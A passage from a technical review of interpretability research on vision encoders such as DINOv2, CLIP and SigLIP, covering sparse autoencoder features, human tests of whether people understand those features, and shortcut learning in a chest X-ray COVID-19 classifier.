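| Matching pursuit (picks features one at a time) | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.32 |

SigLIP ranks first with the first type and last with the third, both on this image set and on the two others. Anyone who had tried only one type would have reported a clear difference between encoders, but the direction of that difference would have depended on the type they chose.

An SAE's monosemanticity score can depend on which encoder is used to measure similarity. Dokme and Vishwanath compared SAEs on DINOv2 and on VideoMAE, a self-supervised video encoder. When they measured the similarity of clips in each encoder's own space, monosemanticity was 0.37 for DINOv2 and 0.97 for VideoMAE. When they used CLIP to measure similarity instead, both scored 0.68. CLIP isn't a neutral measure, but a gap that disappears when the similarity measure changes is poor evidence that one encoder has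 purer features.

### What SAEs have found in DINOv2

Olson and colleagues tested whether features match categories broader than a single class. ImageNet's classes belong to WordNet, a tree in which "killer whale" falls under "whale" and "whale" under "mammal". For a feature that activates on a set $C$ of classes, let $h$ be the narrowest category in the tree that contains them all, and $L(h)$ all the ImageNet classes under it. Then

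$$\text{coverage}=\frac{|C|}{|L(h)|}$$

A feature that responds to every whale class and nothing else has a coverage of 1. If it also responds to one kind of lorry, $h$ becomes something like "physical object" and coverage falls almost to zero.

They trained an SAE on the class token at each of the 40 layers of the largest DINOv2. Of the 491,520 features, 479 had a coverage above 0.99, compared with 6 of 491,520 random directions and none of the 61,440 original units. At the SAEs' rate, about 60 of the original units would have passed, so the SAEs' eightfold advantage in number of candidates doesn't explain the result. However, the measure favours sparse features, because an original unit is almost never exactly zero and so can hardly single out a few classes. The result is evidence that SAEs can find clean categories, but not that most of their features are clean, since only about one in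 a thousand passed.

What the features responded to also depended on layer depth. At layer 24, most features responded either to one class or to many unrelated ones, but 90 features at layer 36 perfectly covered a group of several classes, such as whales, warships, woodwind instruments, or sharks and rays together.

In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a dictionary of about 32,000 features for DINOv2's patch tokens and examined which features the heads for different tasks use. Segmentation relied on features for object borders, and depth estimation on several kinds of visual depth cue. Classification used features they call "Elsewhere", which activate across the image except on the object. A heat map of such a feature highlights the background even though the feature carries information about the object, so someone inspecting it could easily mistake the feature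 for a shortcut.

The same study casts some doubt on the assumption behind SAEs that tokens are sums of independent directions. The directions were less evenly spread than superposition predicts, and the team suggests that tokens may instead be mixtures of typical points, each with its own region of the space. If so, an SAE gives a useful approximation but may split one continuous region into many features.

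### CLIP against DINOv2, and one dictionary for several encoders

Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, trained SAEs on the patch tokens of CLIP and DINOv2. In CLIP they found features for culturally specific subjects, such as Brazil, and for ideas that hold across visual styles, such as accidents, but they found no counterparts in DINOv2. This difference is expected because CLIP was trained on captions, which often name a country or an event. But failing to find a feature in one dictionary is weak evidence that the encoder lacks the information. A probe trained on DINOv2 with photographs from Brazil and similar places would be a stronger test.

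Comparing separate dictionaries also requires matching their features. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) avoided this in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* by training one set of features for a supervised ViT, SigLIP and DINOv2 together. In each step, the program computes features $z$ from one encoder $i$ and uses them to reconstruct the vectors of all the encoders for the same image:

$$\mathcal L=\sum_{j}\big\lVert v^{(j)}-D^{(j)}z^{(i)}\big\rVert^2$$

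Each encoder has its own directions $D^{(j)}$, but feature 500, for example, has to represent the same property in all three. The shared features ranged from colours and textures to parts and whole objects. The team also found features that were largely specific to DINOv2, including some for perspective and depth. The loss rewards shared features, which partly explains why many emerged. The features specific to DINOv2 are more informative because they emerged even though the loss favours shared ones.

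### Local and global features

A patch feature labelled "dog" might respond to fur in its own patch or to a dog anywhere in the picture. Ro and colleagues devised a test to separate these. They take two crops of one image, shifted by a single patch, so that most patches appear in both crops with identical pixels but slightly different surroundings. A local feature should activate on the same patches both times. For feature $j$ they compute

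$$\text{CDS}_j=\frac{1}{K\,D}\sum_{n=1}^{K}\text{EMD}\big(M_{j,1}^{(n)},\,M_{j,2}^{(n)}\big)$$

where $M_{j,1}$ and $M_{j,2}$ are the feature's activation maps on the shared patches, each scaled to sum to 1. EMD, the earth mover's distance, is the average distance one must move the activation to turn one map into the other. $D$ is the diagonal of the shared grid, and $K$ is five images per feature. Most features scored low, with separate peaks at higher values. In CLIP-B/16, 17,329 features fell in the low (local) group and 7,247 in the high (global) group. The global ones activated mainly on high-norm tokens.

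The team then subtracted each group's contribution from the patch tokens and trained new linear probes on what was left. The table shows segmentation scores, where higher is better.

| Encoder | All features | Global features removed | Local features removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT3-B (supervised) | 26.5 | 26.3 | 8.4 |
| DINOv2-B | 25.3 | 26.1 | 15.5 |
| CLIP-B/16 | 25.9 | 26.0 | 11.7 |
| SigLIP 2-B | 35.6 | 35.4 | 16.9 |

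All three kinds of encoder show the same pattern, and depth estimation gave a similar one. But the local group is larger, and the experiment had no control that removed an equal amount of random features, so part of the damage may reflect the amount removed. The results for image classification are less clear. In the version of CLIP-L that takes 336-pixel images, removing the local features raised accuracy from 80.7% to 82.9%, and removing the global ones raised it to 82.1%. Each group can apparently interfere with a linear probe trained on the other.

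In *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models*, Benou and Riklin Raviv (2026) link features of the whole image to features of its patches. They train one SAE on CLIP's image embedding and another on its patch tokens, then learn a sparse matrix that predicts the global features from the local ones. In a test with 11 types of object, this matrix recovered which parts belong to which type with an F1 score of 0.89 (1 is perfect), compared with 0.71 for counting how often the features occur together. The test covered only the features that best matched each annotated part and type, so it provides little evidence about the thousands of others.

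### Which differences between encoders hold up

| Finding | Evidence | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Features and patches match better in DINOv2 than in CLIP | Kravets and colleagues found this through a projector and a language model's SAE; tracking tests on the bare encoders agree | Replicated with different methods |
| CLIP has more features for culture, events and written words | Stevens and colleagues; studies of visual tokens, and of CLIP and DINO trained on the same images, agree about text | Partly replicated |
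| DINOv2 has features for depth that the others lack | Thasarathan and colleagues | One study |
| Large dictionaries harm CLIP's features more than DINOv2's | Klotz and colleagues | One study, with encoders of different sizes |
| One kind of encoder has purer features | Rankings change with the type of SAE and the yardstick | Unsupported |

One team found that features divide into local and global ones in every encoder family it tested. No one seems to have trained matched SAEs on encoders that differ only in their objective, so even the replicated differences between encoders can't be attributed to text supervision alone.

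### Suppressing a feature and watching the head

To test whether a head's output depends on a feature, one removes the feature from chosen tokens and lets the rest of the network run:

$$v'=v-z_j\,d_j$$

Subtracting from the original $v$, rather than passing on the SAE's reconstruction, keeps reconstruction errors out of the result. The effect is the change in the head's output, $g(v)-g(v')$. The control suppresses other features that were about equally strong on the same tokens.

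If a linear head takes $v$ directly, no experiment is needed, because the score $w\cdot v$ falls by exactly $z_j\,(w\cdot d_j)$. The experiment is more informative at an earlier layer, because later layers may be unaffected by the change, amplify it or compensate for it. Stevens and colleagues showed that edits of this kind to patch tokens changed classification and segmentation in the expected way. For example, they removed one material from a segmented scene and left the rest mostly unchanged.

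Dokme and Vishwanath zeroed the ten features an action classifier weighted most heavily, which lowered its accuracy by 9.3 percentage points. Zeroing ten random features did not lower accuracy. The classifier took SAE features as its input, so the result shows what that classifier relied on but not what a head on the original encoder would use. A stricter control would have used random features that activate as often as the ten most heavily weighted ones.

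Benou and Riklin Raviv's method lets a user suppress a local feature in one region, such as a car in a street scene, and recompute the prediction. Their learned matrix carries the change to the global features, bypassing CLIP's own later layers. The result is therefore an estimate of what CLIP would do, which could be checked by editing CLIP's patch tokens. Ro's removal test instead measures what information remains, by training a new probe after each removal.

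As with heat maps, the result depends on both the encoder and the head. Suppressing features can also repair a model, as some researchers have tried with CLIP, but evidence is needed that the repair also works on new images.

### Do the features match human concepts?

Klotz and colleagues compared SAE features with concepts that people had marked in photographs: 312 bird attributes, such as bill shape, and 80 types of everyday object. They trained SAEs on the class tokens of CLIP-L and DINOv2-S and searched for up to three features that together activate on the images that contain each concept. They subtracted an untrained SAE's score from every score, because a larger dictionary finds more matches by chance.

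Then they used an image generator to change one thing at a time, for example turning a plain breast into a spotted one, and kept about 2,900 pairs of birds and 2,500 of scenes. Their second score is

$$\text{alignment}=\Delta_{\text{add}}-\Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is the average change in the activity of the features matched to the added attribute, with each group of features counted as on or off, and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is the same for the removed attribute. The score was near zero for untrained SAEs and random activations. Among older measures, the monosemanticity score hardly distinguished trained SAEs from untrained ones, and a measure of how well the SAE preserves neighbours in the embedding space was higher for the untrained SAE.

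Trained SAEs passed both of the new tests but performed well below a supervised probe, so the embeddings contain much information that no small group of SAE features isolates. Some matches between features and concepts were also misleading. The best feature for "sports ball" responded to tennis scenes, including one with no visible ball. Features for "orange upperparts" responded to birds with orange on any part of the body.

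Larger dictionaries often matched the annotations better but responded less reliably to the edits. With TopK on CLIP and birds, matching improved up to 2,048 features, while alignment peaked early and then dropped sharply. Klotz's team recommends moderate dictionary sizes and 16 to 32 active features. That advice may not apply to SAEs trained on millions of tokens. The bird set has only about 6,000 training images, and the team suspects overfitting because the reconstruction error of two SAE types rose with dictionary size. The drop was milder in DINOv2, even though 4,096 features are nearly 11 times the width of DINOv2-S and only 4 times that of CLIP-L. The difference between the models could be due to their training objectives, their sizes, or something else.

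Chiaburu and colleagues make a more basic objection. The linear representation hypothesis holds that a network's vectors are sums of nearly perpendicular directions, each matching a concept that people understand. An SAE can meet the mathematical requirements, with a large dictionary, few active features and little overlap, even if its features don't match such concepts. The researchers' language-model score did not correlate strongly with monosemanticity, reconstruction or any of the other standard measures across 27 combinations of encoder, SAE and image set. A small survey suggested that the score does follow human judgement.

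The objection is right in principle, but these SAEs were an unusually weak test of it. About half of all features were active on a typical patch in the ReLU type and about a fifth in the TopK type, compared with about one in 800 in Ro's work. Features that are active this often are unlikely to be specific to anything. The captions were another weakness, since a feature for fine texture would score badly if the captioning model never described texture. The warning against using one easily computed measure as a stand-in for interpretability still holds.

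*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests how much of an SAE's apparent success depends on learning its directions. On a language model, an SAE with random, frozen directions explained 43% of the variance, compared with 85% for a fully trained one. The random SAE came closer when a probe could use only the single best feature, scoring 0.67 against 0.72. The gap was wider on a test of causal edits, where it scored 0.56 against 0.72. The study also compared the images that activated rare features in trained and random SAEs on CLIP-B/32. Some trained features at layers 3 and 9 were clearly more coherent than random ones, but many at layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous. Convincing top images are therefore weak evidence that training found meaningful features unless they are compared with top images from a random SAE.

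### Whether single neurons would do

Several studies from 2026 question whether SAEs are necessary. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the hidden units of a language model's MLPs describe its computations as sparsely as SAE features do. Nick Cammarata (October 2026) argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have a single main function if their positive and negative activations are counted separately. Anthropic researchers (November 2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

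If this is true of image encoders, inspectors could skip the SAE and avoid its reconstruction error and its dependence on the random seed. Olson's result doesn't rule out the new argument, which is about the hidden units inside the MLPs. None of the original units Olson tested matched a category, but those units were the coordinates of the class token between layers. The network adds many contributions together in each coordinate of a token, so there is less reason to expect a single meaning from a coordinate than from a hidden unit.

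Nobody appears to have published the same test on CLIP, DINOv2 or SigLIP. The evidence on hidden units in vision is mixed. Inception has a unit that responds to both cats and cars, which counts against the idea. But a handful of MLP units create CLIP's high-norm tokens, and researchers could move these outliers by changing those units alone, which supports it. Separating positive and negative activations may also matter less in vision, because many ViTs use GELU, an activation function whose negative outputs are always small (never below about −0.17). The largest DINOv2, however, uses a gated MLP, whose hidden values can be strongly negative, as in many language models.

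Klotz's edited photographs would make a good test. One could match the 3,072 hidden units of a ViT-B layer to the annotated concepts, do the same for an SAE with 3,072 features trained on that layer's output, and compare how reliably each set responds when a single attribute changes.

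## Measuring whether people understand the features

People can use a feature, whether it comes from a sparse autoencoder or is a single hidden unit, only after working out what it responds to. This is easy to get wrong, since nine photographs of birds may suggest a feature for birds when it responds to the sky behind them. A good test therefore has people predict how the feature responds to images they haven't seen.

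### Matching units to a list of concepts

Early comparisons of networks used a fixed list of concepts instead. For *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) collected images labelled with 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes. For each unit of a convolutional network, their program marks the places where the unit's activation is in its top 0.5%. It compares this mask with the outline of each concept, using the same overlap measure as for DINO's attention maps but adding up the areas over all images before dividing. A unit counts as a detector for the concept it overlaps with most, if the overlap exceeds 0.04. A unit that marks 0.5% of the image area can't score above 0.1 for a concept that covers 5% of it, so this threshold is stricter than it sounds. A layer's score is the number of different concepts its units detect.

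Bau's team also applied a random rotation to the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early supervised network. This mixes the units but loses no information, because the next layer could undo the rotation. The number of detected concepts fell by 80%, so in this network single units were much easier to name than arbitrary directions. Among units that people were able to describe, raters accepted 71% of the program's labels and 91% of the human-written labels in the last convolutional layer. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the program's labels.

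Self-supervised networks of that period, trained on tasks such as colouring grey photographs, had many detectors for textures but few for objects. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) found in a longer study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, that supervised and self-supervised networks formed two separate groups by their number of object detectors. But those self-supervised tasks taught a network far less than DINO's does. The count also includes only detectors for concepts on the list, which omits words such as "left" and "top", so a unit for the top half of a dog has no exact match.

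### Choosing between two photographs

In 2021, Borowski and colleagues introduced a test that doesn't require a list. A participant sees nine images from the top of a unit's activation range and nine from the bottom. The participant then sees two new photographs, one from each end of the range, and tries to pick the one that activates the unit more, with a 50% chance of guessing correctly.

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, ran this test on nine networks, with 84 random units from each and 30 people per unit. Participants answered correctly about 80% of the time. None of the newer networks did better than GoogLeNet, the oldest of the nine, and most differences between networks were not statistically significant. The set included supervised and CLIP versions of both a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B. In both CLIP networks,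 units in later layers were clearly easier to understand than units in early layers. This trend was much weaker in the supervised versions.

The 80% figure overstates how well people understood the units, because the two new photographs came from the extreme ends of each unit's activation range. When the team repeated the test on ResNet-50 and its CLIP version with photographs from the 99th percentile, which still activate a unit strongly, accuracy dropped sharply. Participants had learned what a unit's most extreme images looked like, but they had learned much less about how it responds to other images.

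Human tests are also expensive. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) therefore automates the measurement, and its scores correlate well with the human ones. But an automatic score validated against a human test can inherit that test's flaws.

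### Right answers without understanding

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) showed in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* that the two-photograph test has a serious flaw, because participants can answer correctly without knowing what the unit responds to. For example, if the weakly activating images show corn and so does one of the two new photographs, a participant can choose the other by elimination.

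To measure how much this helps, the team replaced the nine strongly activating images with images from the middle of the unit's range (rank 25,000 of 50,000), which carry almost no information about the unit. Accuracy was still 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, both significantly above the 50% expected by chance.

Elimination therefore helps more with some networks than with others, so their raw scores can't be compared. In 2023, ResNet-50 had scored 83% and ViT-B/32 had scored 80%. Subtracting the new baselines of 60% and 53.6% leaves 23 points for ResNet-50 and about 26 for ViT-B/32, and Colin's team points out that this reverses the ranking. A common correction for guessing also divides by the gap between the baseline and 100%, which gives $(83-60)/(100-60)=0.58$ for ResNet-50 and $(80-53.6)/(100-53.6)=0.57$ for ViT-B/32, putting ResNet-50 slightly ahead again. Because the order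 depends on the correction used, the control makes the old ranking unreliable without establishing a new one.

### Asking people where and what

Colin and colleagues replaced the forced choice with two tasks that participants can't solve by eliminating a wrong answer. They compared two supervised encoders, ViT-S and ViT-B, with DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP, all the same "Base" size as ViT-B. They call the last four "foundation models", meaning general-purpose encoders trained on very large image collections.

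For each encoder, they trained a sparse autoencoder on the patch tokens of the last representation, using ImageNet images. The dictionaries had 3,840 features for ViT-S and 7,680 for the others, with 38 active per token. To find features that matter, they fitted a linear ImageNet classifier to each frozen encoder and took 559 images from different broad categories. For each image, they chose the three features that contributed most to the classifier's prediction, leaving out any that were active on more than 10% of patches. This produced 1,677 trials per encoder, covering between 545 and 1,305 different features depending on the encoder.

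For each feature, participants saw a synthetic image that activates it, nine photographs that activate it strongly, and heat maps of those photographs made with RISE, the random-masking method. In the clicking task, they clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new photograph. In the describing task, they wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The team analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people who passed its attention checks.

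The score for a click, called localizability, depends on the new photograph's heat map. Let $p$ be the percentile of the value at the clicked point, as a fraction, and $p_\mu$ the percentile of the heat map's average value. Then

$$s=\begin{cases}0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p<p_\mu\\[2ex] 0.5+0.5\,\dfrac{p-p_\mu}{1-p_\mu} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If the average value lies at the 60th percentile, a participant who clicks on a point at the 90th scores $0.5+0.5\times0.3/0.4=0.875$. A click at the 30th percentile scores 0.25.

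The study treats 0.5 as chance, which is only approximate. Clicks at random points score $0.75-0.5\,p_\mu$ on average, or 0.45 in this example. If the feature is active in only a small area, the average value may lie at the 80th percentile, and random clicks score 0.35. The scale therefore gives compact features somewhat low scores.

Descriptions received two scores, plausibility and agreement. Plausibility is the average CLIP similarity between the description and small crops around the feature's peak in the nine photographs. Unrelated pairs score about 0.19. Agreement is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature, measured by a text encoder. The table gives medians for the first three columns and averages for confidence.

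| Encoder | Clicking (0–100) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT-B | 86 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| Supervised ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

The supervised ViT-B beat all four foundation models on clicking, plausibility and agreement. The small supervised encoder also beat them on all three, but it led CLIP and DINOv3 by less than one point on the clicking task.

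DINOv2 received the highest confidence ratings although it came last in both clicking and agreement. Asking people whether a feature makes sense to them is therefore a poor way to compare encoders. Confidence may still help sort the features of a single encoder. In the 2023 study, people who saw natural photographs as examples were more often right when they were confident, for almost every network.

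### How well the result holds up

Colin's team checked several possible problems, but some of the most important ones remain open.

| Possible problem | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RISE may put the feature in the wrong place | Scored the same clicks with HSIC, another masking method | ViT-B stayed first, but its lead shrank |
| A sparse autoencoder's features may be accidents of one run | Trained a second one and kept only features with a close match in it | Scores moved by at most 3.3 points, and both supervised encoders stayed ahead |
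| The autoencoders may fit some encoders better | Compared reconstruction quality | SigLIP had the best reconstruction and nearly the worst clicking score |
| CLIP may favour some descriptions | Scored them with six other vision-language models | The two supervised encoders took the top two places every time |
| Features chosen for ImageNet classification may favour supervised encoders | None | Open |
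| Autoencoders trained only on ImageNet may miss other features | None | Open |
| Other layers may give another ranking | None | Open |
| The encoders learned from different images | None | Open |

The HSIC check weakens the result more than the authors' summary suggests. They report that the broad ordering survives, but ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 falls from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S, the small supervised encoder, drops below both DINOv3 and CLIP. With HSIC, ViT-B scores 73.8, DINOv3 72.4, CLIP 72.2, ViT-S 69.2, DINOv2 64.9 and SigLIP 57.8. DINOv2 and SigLIP are well behind with either method.

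The six alternative scorers rule out a quirk of one CLIP model as the explanation, but all six could share a bias because they learned from captions, which mostly name objects. If the supervised encoders have more features for whole objects, people's descriptions of those features may score higher with all six. The agreement measure is somewhat reassuring because it doesn't use images and still favours the supervised encoders.

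The most serious open problem is the study's reliance on ImageNet. The team used it to train the autoencoders, select the features and test people, and supervised encoders learn to recognise classes like those in ImageNet. This selection may be especially unfair to DINOv2. Fel, Wang and colleagues found that classification from DINOv2 relies on "Elsewhere" features, which are active everywhere except on the object. A participant who assumes that such a feature marks the object will click in the wrong place. The border and depth features that other heads use were also less likely to be selected. Repeating the study with features that matter for segmentation would show how much of the gap comes from the way the team selected features.

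The clicking task also needs the control that exposed the flaw in the older test. Someone who learns nothing from the examples may click on the main object and still score well for any encoder whose features tend to lie on objects. The study doesn't report clicks by people who saw uninformative examples, so we don't know how much of the 86 points reflects understanding.

The choice of layer probably matters most for SigLIP. It tracks objects much better from layer 16 than from its last layer, so its features may also be easier to locate in layers before the last. For CLIP, the 2023 test suggests that late layers are a good choice, although it used single units.

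Finally, the study included only six encoders, and only one of the supervised ones matches the others in size. The two supervised encoders differ by 5.7 points in the clicking task, nearly as much as ViT-B and CLIP do. The authors acknowledge that the gap might shrink or reverse in larger models. There is fairly good evidence that people understand DINOv2's and SigLIP's ImageNet-relevant output features less well than a supervised ViT-B's. The evidence is much weaker for CLIP and DINOv3, and none of it shows that large-scale pretraining is the cause.

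### What goes with understandable features

Colin and colleagues looked for properties of an encoder that predict how well people understand its features. They correlated the three scores with performance on standard tasks, with the locality of the features, and with several measures of similarity to human perception. These are the main results:

| Property of the encoder | Clicking | Plausibility | Agreement |
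|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet accuracy | −0.48 | −0.60 | −0.48 |
| Segmentation | −0.54 | −0.77 | −0.69 |
| Grouping patches by object | 0.12 | 0.09 | −0.12 |
| Locality of features | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Coarse human similarity judgements (THINGS) | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Fine human similarity judgements (NIGHTS) | −0.41 | −0.47 | −0.33 |
| Attending to the same regions as people | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

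With six encoders, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 in magnitude to be significant at the usual 5% level. None of the correlations with task performance does, and the authors conclude that interpretability is independent of capability. This conclusion is too strong, because the correlation of −0.77 with segmentation might mean that better encoders are harder to understand, and six encoders are too few to tell. The data do show that high accuracy doesn't guarantee understandable features.

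Locality means that a feature's activity is concentrated in a small part of the image. The team measured it on the RISE heat maps with the Hoyer score:

$$H(x)=\frac{\sqrt n-\lVert x\rVert_1/\lVert x\rVert_2}{\sqrt n-1}$$

where $n$ is the number of pixels, $\lVert x\rVert_1$ the sum of their values and $\lVert x\rVert_2$ the square root of the sum of their squares. A uniform map scores 0 and a single active pixel scores 1. With four pixels, two of them equally active and the others at zero, the score is 0.59. The formula ignores whether the active pixels are next to each other. A second measure, based on how well the heat maps compress, partly captures this, and it correlated significantly only with agreement.

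It makes sense that locality helps, because people know where to look when a feature is active only on a bicycle's wheel, but have to guess what the regions have in common when it is active over half the street. However, the locality score, the participants' examples and the correct answers for clicks all came from the same heat maps. If RISE produced blurry maps for one encoder, that encoder would appear less local and people would also find its features harder to understand, even if the features themselves were compact.

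In an earlier study, Zimmermann and colleagues found little evidence that units with sharply localised activation were easier to understand than other units in the same convolutional network, with rank correlations from −0.24 to 0.14. Units active on few images weren't clearly easier either. These results don't strictly conflict with Colin's study, which compares averages across encoders and uses sparse autoencoder features. But if locality makes features understandable, it should also predict which features of a single encoder people understand. The thousands of features tested in Colin's study would allow a direct check.

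DINOv3 is the authors' main reason to hope that training can make features easier for people to understand. It scored almost nine points above DINOv2 in the clicking task, and its training includes Gram anchoring, which protects local patch similarities. However, DINOv3 also had more training data, a different patch size and a much larger teacher. In controlled experiments, Weng and colleagues found that Gram anchoring doesn't reliably restore local detail, so it may not explain the gain.

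The other strong correlation is with human similarity judgements. In THINGS, people see three objects and pick the odd one out, which shows how they group things into broad categories. Encoders that group objects more like people do had more understandable features. Finer judgements, such as how alike two kinds of butterfly are, did not predict understanding. A second dataset of coarse judgements gave correlations of 0.60 to 0.71, too weak to be significant with six encoders.

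Locality and coarse similarity may also be correlated across these encoders, in which case only one of them may matter. The team calculated 33 correlations, so one or two would reach the 5% level by chance even if nothing were related. Only the 0.99 correlation between locality and plausibility would remain significant after a strict correction for this. Training one encoder with and without a locality loss, and testing people on both versions, would be far more convincing than more correlations.

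### Comparisons that favour self-supervised encoders

In *Language Model as Visual Explainer*, Yang and Wang (2024) got a different result for the original DINO. ChatGPT writes a tree of attributes for each class, such as a dog's wet nose, and a program finds or generates pictures of each attribute. For a test image, the program selects the attributes in the predicted class's tree whose pictures have embeddings closest to the image's. The score measures how well these attributes match a tree that people have checked, and 100 is a perfect match.

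DINO's ViT-S/16 scored 26.6 and the supervised ViT-S/16 scored 25.7, although the supervised encoder was slightly more accurate on ImageNet. Yang and Wang conclude that self-supervised transformers separate attributes better, but MoCo-v3, the other self-supervised method they tested on ViT-S/16, scored 25.3, below the supervised version. All five self-supervised ResNet-50s also scored below their supervised counterpart. Choosing attributes at random from the predicted class's tree gave 24.2 for the supervised ViT-S/16, only 1.5 below its actual score, and DINO's lead over that encoder is just 0.9.

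An advantage of this comparison over Colin's is that the self-supervised encoders also trained on ImageNet images. But the comparison measures how the encoder arranges whole images relative to pictures of attributes. An encoder could arrange them well even if none of its features made sense to a person, so the result doesn't contradict the clicking test.

A master's thesis from MIT, *Contrasting contrastive and supervised models interpretability* (You, 2021), compared single units in a self-supervised contrastive network with those in an equivalent supervised one. The contrastive network's units tended to respond to parts of objects, such as the top half of a dog or the left half of a person, while the supervised network's units tended to respond to whole objects. Heat maps also showed the contrastive network focusing on more specific parts of the image. These results are nearly the opposite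 of Colin's finding that foundation models have more diffuse features.

The thesis examined raw units in an earlier generation of network, so both findings may be correct. They also suggest why it is useful to ask people both where a feature responds and what it represents. If a feature responds to the left half of a person, people might easily point to that region but struggle to name the feature, and a list of whole objects would not include it.

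Automated scores can give different encoder rankings even for the same features. In tests by Chiaburu and colleagues, the supervised ViT had a higher monosemanticity score than DINOv2 and SigLIP in all nine combinations of autoencoder and image set. On the score based on a language model's predictions from captions, it came last in six of the nine, all with the two autoencoder types that had unusually many active features. With the sparsest type, it came first once and second twice, so the language-model score is not clear evidence against supervised encoders.

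Chiaburu and colleagues also gave 16 people two features to interpret, one for branches and one for water. The language model's predictions correlated with the features' true activations at 0.66 and 0.88, while people's averaged 0.51 and 0.63. With more features, a language model might do well on many that people find confusing. Its score is useful for deciding which features to show people, but it doesn't measure how well people understand them.

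### Testing the features of one encoder

None of these studies show whether a hospital's radiologists would understand the features behind its own classifier, but the clicking task is easy to adapt to test this. The inspector selects the features that contribute most to the deployed head and takes the images from the hospital's scanners. Half of the radiologists see the strongest examples of a feature, and the other half see examples from the middle of its range. The difference between the two groups' scores measures how much the radiologists learned from the strongest examples, apart from any habit of clicking on the obvious abnormality.

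Testing many features once is better than testing a few repeatedly. In a pilot with 80 DINOv2 units, Colin and colleagues found that a random 30 gave a more stable overall score than all 80 with only one image and three trials each. Part of that advantage is automatic, because the 30 units came from the same 80 that defined the correct answer. The new images should also include some that activate the feature only moderately, since people's understanding failed on such images in the 2023 test.

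## Finding and removing shortcuts in a shared encoder

A feature can be easy to understand but wrong to rely on. If the X-rays of sick patients carry a typed label, a classifier can do well in testing by detecting the label. This is a shortcut, also called a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its questioner for cues.

A shortcut in a shared encoder can damage every head that developers build on it, whereas a shortcut in a single classifier damages only one task. *HERO* (2026), which presents an encoder for tissue slides, warns that any model built on such an encoder inherits whatever it stores about the hospital, scanner or stain. That is slightly too strong, because a head can ignore a cue that didn't help during its own training. But the cue often does help, because the head's training images tend to contain the same marks. The test images usually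 contain them too, so test accuracy doesn't reveal the shortcut.

### A COVID-19 classifier that relied on annotations

The clearest case comes from *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, a 2024 preprint by Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues that *Nature Machine Intelligence* later published, according to their institute, BIFOLD. They trained a linear classifier to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays, using vectors from PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on radiology images and captions. To imitate the shortage of data early in the pandemic, they merged two collections. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) collection came from a single hospital and contained no COVID-19 cases. The other, hosted on GitHub, came from many sources and contained both positive and negative cases.

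The classifier scored 88.6% on the test set. This is class-balanced accuracy, the average of the share of positives it caught and the share of negatives it cleared. On the GitHub images alone, it scored 75.2%. The false alarms account for the difference:

| Source of the negative images | Images | False alarms | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 45 | 0 | 0% |
| GitHub | 25 | 10 | 40% |
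| Both | 70 | 10 | 14% |

A false-positive rate of 14% could be mistaken for ordinary error, and it depends on how many test images come from each source. Only 168 of the 2,720 negatives in the training set came from GitHub, and a test set with the same proportions would have given this classifier a false-positive rate of about 2.5%. The 40% rate is uncertain because it comes from only 25 images (95% interval about 23% to 59%), but even the low end is far above the rate for NIH images.

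Comparing sources requires a record of where each image came from. Kauffmann's team also looked for the cause without that information, using BiLRP, which divides the similarity of two images among pairs of locations. For pairs of COVID-19 X-rays, the similarity came mainly from written annotations on both images. Heat maps of the classifier's score also highlighted annotations, some as evidence for COVID-19 and those in the upper right corner as evidence against it. The marks on NIH images are much more uniform than those on GitHub images. A negative image from GitHub usually lacks the mark that the classifier had learned to associate with negatives, so the classifier often misclassified it as positive.

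PubMedCLIP made the annotations easy for the classifier to use, but the merged data also contributed to the shortcut. Every positive image came from GitHub and 94% of the negative training images came from NIH, so a classifier on any encoder would have gained by telling the two collections apart. The study doesn't report testing a second encoder on this task or erasing the annotations to see whether the false alarms disappeared.

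### How the shortcut depends on the training

The team compared encoders more directly by training linear classifiers on four ResNet-50 networks: CLIP, a supervised network, and the self-supervised SimCLR and Barlow Twins, which learn to give two crops of the same image similar vectors. The two tasks were to distinguish 8 ImageNet classes of truck and 16 classes of fish. BiLRP suggested that CLIP relied on printed logos and human faces, and that SimCLR and Barlow Twins relied on people in the centre of the picture.

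The team then built test sets in which these cues no longer helped. They added a logo, like one found on photographs of garbage trucks, to every truck image. For fish, they kept only photographs with people in them and reweighted the classes so that a person's presence didn't favour any of them. All figures are accuracies in percent.

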